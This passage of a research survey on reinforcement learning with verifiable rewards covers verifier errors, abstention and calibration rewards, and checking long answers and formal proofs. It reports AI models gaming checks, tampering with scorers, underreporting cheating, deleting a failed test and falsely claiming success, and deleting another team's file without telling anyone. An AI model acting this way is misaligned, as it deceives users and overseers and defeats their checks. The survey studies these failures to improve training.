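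*Thinking Inertia* (2026) puts the same mathematics questions, taken from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and with numerical answers, to Qwen3-32B in three forms: with options, with a proposed answer to confirm or reject, and with no candidate answer. When instructed not to reason, the model could more easily reply with a bare answer if it was shown a candidate. Without one, it always wrote something relevant before answering. The study tests a finished model, but if the same holds in training, a yes/no question makes it easier for a policy to drop its reasoning as well as to guess.

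Guo and colleagues' two-option experiments, the nearest substitute for a controlled training test, suggest that the choice of wrong answer matters. A yes/no question has no distractors, but its writer can choose which claim to ask about. "Does the journey take 85 minutes?" forces the policy to calculate, while "Does the journey take three minutes?" does not. The writer also has to balance the answers. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a policy can earn 70% of the available reward by always answering "yes".

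Some developers screen these questions out instead. *Big-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics dataset for reinforcement learning, uses a text search for phrases such as "true" and "false" in the stored answer or the last line of the solution. A 70-billion-parameter language model then looks for true/false, yes/no and multiple-choice questions that the search missed.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

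Every method so far changes the question, but a developer can also change the reward. The usual reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a policy does better by guessing, which has some chance of earning 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, and finds that the vast majority of popular evaluations use it.

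Exams for people sometimes subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs c and abstaining earns 0, a policy that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)c from answering. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. With c = 3, confidence must be above 75%. Setting c to 1/(n − 1) gives a blind guess among n options an expected score of zero, so the penalty is 1 on a yes/no question and 1/3 on a question with four options.

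In GRPO, a penalty for wrong answers matters only when some responses abstain. If every response is either right or wrong, replacing 0 with −c stretches and shifts the rewards, and the advantage formula undoes both changes. Suppose that, of eight responses to a question, two are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". With c = 1, the advantages are +1.51 for a correct answer, −0.90 for a wrong one and +0.30 for abstaining. Under the ordinary reward, abstaining would have an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. But if the policy never says "I don't know" during training, the penalty cannot reinforce abstaining.

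*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a separate reward for abstaining and varies its size. Moderate values greatly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Supervised training in abstention beforehand, if applied carefully, could also help the model abstain on more of the questions where it should.

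*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives "I don't know" the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, abstained on 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Over all the questions, correct answers fell from about 49% to 44%, and wrong answers fell from about 50% to 28%. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained on 55.2%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

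Abstaining every time would be the safest policy under this reward, because it always earns the maximum. Qwen3-8B still answered most of the GPQA questions, so something other than the reward must have kept it from always abstaining, perhaps a penalty for moving away from the original model or the limited length of training. A longer run could produce a model that answers much less often.

A reward for *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, avoids this problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and used the reward

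$$r = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². It therefore pays the policy to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly. A blind guess among four options is worth 1/16 on average, compared with 1/4 under the ordinary reward.

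Some scoring rules for forecasts would not work. A logarithmic score, for example, is also best when q = p, but its penalties have no limit. At p = 0.25, an honest answer would have an expected reward of about −0.31. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get exactly 0, so the policy would get a higher expected reward by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier score, the absurd answer still gets 0, but the honest one has an expected reward of 0.0625.

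Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy was 62.1% with the calibration reward and 63.0% with ordinary RLVR, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the calibration reward and 0.37 with RLVR. On six other datasets, including two multiple-choice ones, RLVR widened the untrained model's gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the calibration reward narrowed it to 0.21. The RLVR model wasn't trained to state its confidence, so a fairer comparison is a separate classifier that predicts whether its answers are right. The classifier's gaps were 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to those of the calibration reward, but it requires a second large model.

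Even when a model's stated confidence is calibrated, training still reinforces lucky guesses. If all eight responses to a four-option question are guesses and each states a confidence of 25%, the two correct ones earn 0.4375 and the others earn −0.0625. Standard GRPO rescales these rewards to +1.73 and −0.58, the same values it would produce if the responses had stated no confidence.

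## How models earn reward without doing the task

A policy can learn to repeat any behavior that a faulty check always accepts, although it cannot make its blind guesses luckier. Some researchers have argued that rule-based checks prevent this. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who say that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite the developers of the PRIME training method, who call exact matching unhackable.

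The developer wants working software or sound reasoning, but an automatic check, even one as consistent as a compiler, tests only for something that usually comes with it. This gap exists even in formal proof. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 findings in five benchmarks of formal problems, including empty statements that are trivial to prove and statements that have no proof.

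### Errors with a trigger

Random verifier errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors depend on some property of the response other than its correctness, such as its format or a keyword. If a keyword makes the verifier accept wrong responses, the policy can learn to write that keyword, and the error becomes an *exploitable false positive*.

Egashira and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic tasks by adding faults to a rule-based checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt after training with the fault-free checker. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

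The damage tracked how often the policy produced the trigger before training, multiplied by the average advantage of the responses that contained it. Suppose a policy solves a question 70% of the time, and any response with the trigger is wrong. If the trigger always earns the reward, responses with it average 1 and ordinary attempts average 0.7, so GRPO makes the trigger more likely. If it works half the time, those responses average 0.5 and GRPO makes it less likely. Exploits have the largest advantage on the hardest questions, because ordinary attempts earn the least there. On a question that the policy solves only 20% of the time, the trigger that works half the time would average 0.5 against 0.2 for ordinary attempts, so GRPO would make it more likely.

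Training also has few chances to reinforce a rare trigger. If one response in a thousand contains the trigger, it appears in only about one in 125 groups of eight responses.

"Certainly" caused a plateau instead of a collapse, perhaps because the policy can still answer correctly after opening with that word. Once every response begins with "Certainly", they all earn a reward of 1 and learning stops. The word "python" may have appeared in responses that gave code instead of an answer.

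Youden's index (J) gives little warning of such a flaw. If 1% of wrong responses contain a trigger that always gets them accepted, and the verifier makes no other errors, J is 0.99. If training spreads the trigger to every response, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to a fully reliable check at intervals. When they switched every 10 steps, training that had plateaued was only delayed. They had to use the reliable check every 2 steps to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

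### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Those experiments used artificial faults. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary way of checking logic puzzles accepts some wrong answers, which a model can exploit. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for the simplest rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

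The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier cannot compare the response with a stored answer. Instead, it applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks whether each one gets the right label. A response that only lists each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", also passes, although it ignores the instruction to find a pattern and could not classify a new train.

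Helff and colleagues detect these lists by renaming every train and car, leaving colors and other attributes unchanged, and applying the same response to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to a train by its old name.

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3 often submitted lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as trained without RLVR, never did. Of the 498 shortcuts across all the models, 458 came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some lists were disguised as rules, such as one from GPT-5 whose condition was a string of individual cars.

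These models differ in much more than RLVR, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the lists. Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of the same base model, differing only in whether the verifier used the original puzzle or the renamed version. The copy trained with the original puzzle earned reward that rose above its score on renamed puzzles midway through training, and the gap kept widening, while the other copy's gap stayed near zero.

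Renaming the trains closes only this loophole. A response could still list every attribute of each eastbound train, and that list would still pass after the renaming. The verifier would need a separate limit on rule length to exclude it.

### Leaky unit tests

A faulty verifier does not always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Wrong programs sometimes pass all the tests for an exercise. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 tests per exercise and catches many of these programs.

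Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success before collecting the data. Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises for 400 steps, basing the reward on either the original tests or the extra ones. Zhang repeated each version five times and used the extra tests to score all the resulting models on new exercises.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new exercises scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The small difference is more convincing because this scoring should, if anything, have favored the models trained with the extra tests.

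The original tests still rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. But these programs did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained for twice as long, and the models already wrote the same wrong outputs before training.

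Developers can also find such leaks with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted fairly well on which exercises wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false rewards.

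### Why one flaw spread and the other did not

Listing the labels earns the reward on every train puzzle, so rewarding it on one puzzle makes it more likely on the rest. The wrong MBPP programs shared no such general method. In the largest group of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate hacking. Rewarding a mistake in one exercise therefore gives the policy little to reuse in the next.

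Zhang's result may not hold for stronger models or longer runs, where a policy might find a trick that works across many exercises. In Zhang's experiments, better tests mainly made the training reward more accurate and did little to improve the models' skill.

A policy that can alter the program that scores it can earn reward without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first learned from example responses, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of these six, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and their actual performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all, even after learning from the examples, so a model's earlier behavior matters as well as the opportunity to hack.

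In similar experiments by Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini, a small model, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the programming problems. Early attempts at hacking can fail and become less common, then return and succeed, so a developer who sees them disappear midway through a run cannot assume that the problem is over. This rebound happened most readily when the model had few chances to earn the reward properly.

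### Correct answers from shallow methods

Spurious rewards, for correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, also occur when there are no options to guess from.

Suppose a model must find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in 7, 2, 5, 3, 8, which is the largest number of entries that can be picked from left to right so that each is larger than the one before. The answer is 3, as in 2, 5, 8. Of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers, 61 have the same answer, so a policy that always outputs 3 earns the reward about half the time without using the list.

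Training experiments on this problem and on activity scheduling used questions with a single best solution, so a program could check the answers completely. RLVR improved scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics instead of new reasoning strategies. These heuristics can help on questions similar to the training ones but may fail when the questions change.

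### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training makes a policy worse at the task while its reward improves. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The average reward is p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Correctness falls whenever

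$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Even when the verifier accepts more responses overall, correctness can fall if hacks replace enough of the correct responses among those accepted. For example, if the share of responses accepted rises from 50% to 70% while the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up by 20 points, but the share of all responses that are correct drops from 40% to 35%. In Zhang's experiment, the rate of false positives did not grow, so the policy could improve even though the verifier accepted some wrong responses.

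The growth of q depends on how the three groups of responses are related inside the model. Writing G for correct responses, H for hacks and N for rejected responses, Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each s is the direction of parameter change that makes that group more likely. The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks earn more of the reward when they are more common, which can create a feedback loop. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, if a verifier checks only the end of an answer, learning to get the ending right may increase the probability of a hack more than that of a complete solution.

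In a simulation, reward and correctness both improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses. At an initial 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to make hacking easy and had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included 30% hacks. The result therefore shows how large the gap can become, but it isn't evidence of how often such gaps arise.

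They also prove that the training log alone cannot reveal whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Two tasks can share a verifier whose accepted responses are all correct for one task but sometimes wrong for the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the runs produce identical logs, and no monitor that uses only the log can tell them apart. A person who reads the responses can still spot mistakes by using their own knowledge of what is correct.

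Moya and colleagues' remedy uses this kind of knowledge. They audit some accepted responses for correctness and add a correction that makes the known hacks less likely. They remove any part of the correction that would change how quickly acceptance rises, so the model has to replace hacks with correct responses. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% with a quarter audited. These audits were always right, which is much harder to achieve for essays or large programs.

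### Whether training changes what models aim at

A policy can learn behavior that exploits a check without representing the check or aiming to pass it. Some researchers worry that training could also produce *reward seekers*, models that try to satisfy whatever determines their reward, even against their users' wishes. The two kinds of policy may behave identically in training but differ when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

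Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set up this conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They fine-tuned each one on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation.

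A model could not satisfy both sides, so its code showed which one it favored. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, list comprehensions might have become more common just because the documents repeatedly mentioned them. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, which suggests that the training had strengthened a tendency to please it.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. One replication done during a training course cannot overturn the result for o3, which was trained differently. But Helff and colleagues found that Olmo 3 exploits the check on train puzzles. Together, the two Olmo 3 results suggest that a model can learn to exploit a faulty check without a measurable preference for pleasing its grader.

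A commenter on the forum post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks that o3 would not tamper with its own reward mechanism if it could, and that it tries to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. The commenter still expects that reinforcement learning might lead sufficiently capable models to pursue something close to reward, with similar dangers.

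Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that learning to cheat on training tasks can generalize to broad misalignment, meaning conduct that goes against the developers' intentions well beyond those tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that another Anthropic study found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

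*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in Olmo-7b, so the problem also occurs outside Anthropic's models. The most extreme examples of misbehavior came from models that learned about the hacks from their prompts, but some models that learned about them from synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall.

These findings may not apply to every false positive. Zhang points out that the wrong MBPP programs looked like honest attempts and lacked the cheating that the wider misbehavior seems to depend on. Rewarding an accidental bug may therefore be less dangerous than rewarding a model for knowingly evading a test, but Zhang did not test this.

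Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The same reasoning fits the spread of label lists across the train puzzles.

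### Current cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements of cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. These tasks go well beyond questions with short answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

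Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. The table gives the rates for eight of them, including the lowest and the highest. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's account.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
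| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not for the difference between 1% and 50%. The rates at the bottom of the table suggest that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking but have not ended it. Cawley (2026) covered the results on TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, under the question "The end of reward hacking?"

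Cybersecurity tests are closer to the closed-form questions in this report's earlier experiments. A model must find a hidden string called a flag, and a program checks whether its answer exactly matches the correct flag. A match proves that the model has the flag, but not that it solved the task to get it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on such tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counted attempts to cheat, such as searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or 67 of its 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). OpenAI's newer models have much lower rates in Gray Swan's test, but the two tests use different tasks and definitions, so their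 figures can't be compared to measure a decline.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes came from cheating. Prompts that forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

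An exploit can also spread between models after training. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). In total, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

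Rates in ordinary use appear to be lower, although they cover different conduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang of the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

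## Why long and open-ended answers are hard to check

The cheating described so far exploited checks that were right most of the time. Nobody has a check that reliable for most essays and advice. There are several reasons for this, all covered by the term "open-ended", and each makes a different part of the automatic check fail.

| Difficulty | Example task | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Many acceptable answers | Recommend affordable places to stay in Hong Kong | Comparison: a good list may share no hotel with the reference answer |
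| No final answer to extract | Plan a science project for a secondary-school class | Extraction: the whole plan is the answer |
| Several qualities to trade off | Turn down a dangerous request helpfully | The score: 1 or 0 cannot record partial success |
| Competent people disagree | Pick the better of two endings for a short story | The key: two good editors may write different ones |
| Truth is costly or slow to establish | Write the biography of a little-known lawyer | The key: somebody has to research every claim |

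*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the Hong Kong and science-project requests. The dangerous request comes from *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a response that explains the risk, refuses, cites the relevant rule and offers a safer alternative. A response that does three of these is better than one that does none, but a pass/fail check gives both 0. Giving separate points for each element would fix that, but then the developer has to decide how much a missing explanation matters compared with a missing alternative.

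A task can have one of these difficulties without the others. Unit tests can check programming exercises even though each exercise has many acceptable answers. "Will the central bank raise interest rates in March?" is a yes/no question, but its answer key doesn't exist until March. For the two story endings, a program can easily compare the letters A and B, although the key only records one editor's taste. Short answers therefore make extraction and comparison easy, but they don't provide a trustworthy key.

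### How judging errors accumulate

A long answer usually makes many statements that can be right or wrong separately. A common way to check its accuracy is to split it into short claims, such as "she was born in Leeds", and have a language model judge each one against documents from a web search. Suppose a response contains 20 claims and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right is

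$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 40 claims, the chance that the judge gets every verdict right falls to 13%. To get every verdict right 95% of the time for an answer with 20 claims, the judge would need to be 99.7% accurate on each claim.

How much the judge's errors matter depends on how the developer turns the verdicts into a reward. If the reward is 1 only when every claim passes, an entirely true response passes 36% of the time, and a response with one false claim passes about 2% of the time. The difference between these pass rates, known as Youden's index, is 0.34, compared with 0.90 when the same judge checks a single short answer.

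If the reward is instead the share of claims that pass, the judge's errors partly cancel. The entirely true response scores 0.95 on average, and the response with one false claim scores 0.905. But the judge's errors typically shift either score by about 0.05, which is roughly the gap between them.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one misleading web page can cause wrong verdicts on several claims. This clustering makes a fully correct set of verdicts more likely than 36%. It also means the judge may repeat the same mistakes on the same topic, which a policy can learn to exploit.

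### One pass/fail bit for a whole answer

Even a perfect pass/fail verdict contains little information about a long response. If a response with 20 claims fails, any of 1,048,575 combinations of true and false claims could have caused the failure. GRPO then makes every token in the response less likely, including those in any true claims. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains models to check facts by searching for evidence, describes the same problem. If only the final verdict is rewarded, two responses that reach the same verdict get identical credit, however much their searches differ in quality.

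Over many responses, training can still identify false claims, because they appear more often in the responses that fail. But this requires some responses to pass, since the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. If each of the 20 claims is true 90% of the time, 12% of responses are entirely true, and 35% of groups of eight contain no such response. If each claim is true 80% of the time, 91% of groups contain none.

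The policy can also pass more often by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a response with five claims is entirely true 59% of the time.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested a reward of this kind on long answers as well as on the short questions described earlier. A language model compares the whole response with retrieved web documents in one pass and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction. Claims that the documents neither support nor contradict can pass, so a reward of 1 is much easier to reach than if every claim had to be confirmed.

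After this training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model had mostly dropped wrong claims. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, fell from 54.7% to 53.9%. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

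In the same study, a finer reward, which gave credit for claims that the documents supported, did worse than the pass/fail reward. It lowered the average share of incorrect claims on two long-form tests from 61.9% to 40.6%, compared with 37.5% for the pass/fail reward. It also cut the AlpacaEval score to 42.2%. The policy had learned to write vague, trivially true statements, or true facts that had little to do with the question. A pass/fail reward gives the policy less information but also less partial credit, and the reduced partial credit seems to have mattered more here.

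### Rewards for factual accuracy

A reward based only on the share of correct claims favors short answers. A response with one correct fact scores 100%, while a detailed one with 49 correct facts and one mistake scores 98%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined accuracy with detail and relevance:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judged better than the original model's answer}]$$

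Here T is the number of claims in the response, F is the number that the evidence supports, and λ and μ are weights. Responses in the wrong format get −1.

The last term is there because an answer can be accurate and detailed but still miss the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such facts raise the accuracy term as well as the detail term. A response with 10 supported claims out of 12 scores 10/13, or 0.77, for accuracy, and adding 10 true but irrelevant claims raises that to 20/23, or 0.87.

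With the full reward, the share of incorrect claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six test sets, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages padding differently. It subtracts a fixed amount ε from the reward for every claim and adds 1 for each correct one, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above ε. Responses that fail thresholds for relevance and other qualities get −1.

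In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce such gains by rebuilding five training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues. None fully reproduced its published results. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the resulting models on the same questions. No method improved substantially on the original model.

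In a reproduction using Chen and colleagues' reward, the share of supported claims in biographies was 34.2% after training, compared with 35.1% before. A combined measure of accuracy and detail rose by a statistically significant 1.7 points once irrelevant claims were removed. The reproduction does not refute the original result, because it used about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters.

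FAITH, a method whose rewards were designed for short questions, had the highest share of supported claims in its biographies, at 37.4%, but those biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average.

Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. They describe this as reward hacking. But the other methods that produced long answers included such claims in up to 46% of biographies, so the figures show that the reward increases with padding but don't show that training made padding more common.

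The measurements are unreliable. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims as supported or not, and they agreed with each other on 78% of them. The automatic judge matched their consensus on 84%. If it had the same 84% chance of matching on each of 20 independent claims, it would match on all 20 only about 3% of the time.

The judge was also wrong more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Where the two researchers agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, because a true claim counts as unsupported when the search finds no evidence for it. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the scores by about twenty points, a larger change than any training method produced in the models that wrote long answers.

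Checking claims also takes time and many searches. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured two common methods. When run one step at a time, they took 198 and 235 seconds per check and used about 52 and 33 searches, respectively. Running the steps in parallel cut the time to about 11 seconds but did not reduce the number of searches. At 33 searches each, checking the 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would take more than 170 million searches.

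### A formal proof of any length

Length alone doesn't make an answer hard to check. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), it came without a paper, as code in the proof language Lean. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

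Lean's *kernel*, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, applies fixed logical rules to every step. A model judge estimates whether each step is plausible, so its errors accumulate in a way the kernel's don't. A judge that made one random mistake per million lines on average would have about one chance in 24 million of judging 17 million lines correctly.

A formal proof can be written in many acceptable ways and has no short final result to extract, but a verifier can still reliably score it 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method called JURY-RL, which uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the answer key only if the verifier Lean can confirm it. One model averaged 35.40 across nine tests when trained with this method and 35.56 when trained with real answer keys. But the method first has to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers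 it accepted were correct.

Translation is the weak point because Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. This check was comparatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed. People could check that short statement and the definitions behind it without reading 17 million lines.

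Many other formal statements have had less scrutiny. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the audit mentioned earlier, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem sets, 10,318 problems in total, and reported 4,833 findings. Most of the findings are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. A computer could certify the fault for 398 findings. Half of these came from one set that declared statements as axioms, which a model can cite as if they were already proved.

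Other faults are harder to notice. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different there. One statement omitted the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Another left out half of the question, and a third had contradictory assumptions, so anything could be proved from them.

Such faults can raise or lower a model's score. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, two proof-writing models went from solving none of them to solving three and two. Correcting statements that had been too weak lowered the scores. In training, an impossible statement gives every response a reward of 0, and a statement that is too weak rewards proofs that don't solve the intended problem. The AI system Aristotle proved the formal version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's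 problems, but that version was weaker than the problem he had intended.

The software around the kernel can also fail. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on a bug that let a Lean command report success without the usual kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Careful human review does not remove all errors in translating theorems into formal language. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had formalized and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then helped find mistakes in the translations of 11 papers. Seven other published papers had themselves left out an assumption, and the theorem was false without it.

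A formal proof is easy to check because exact rules define what counts as valid. Nobody knows how to write such rules for a clear explanation or a moving story, even one only a paragraph long.

### Whether checkable training improves open-ended answers

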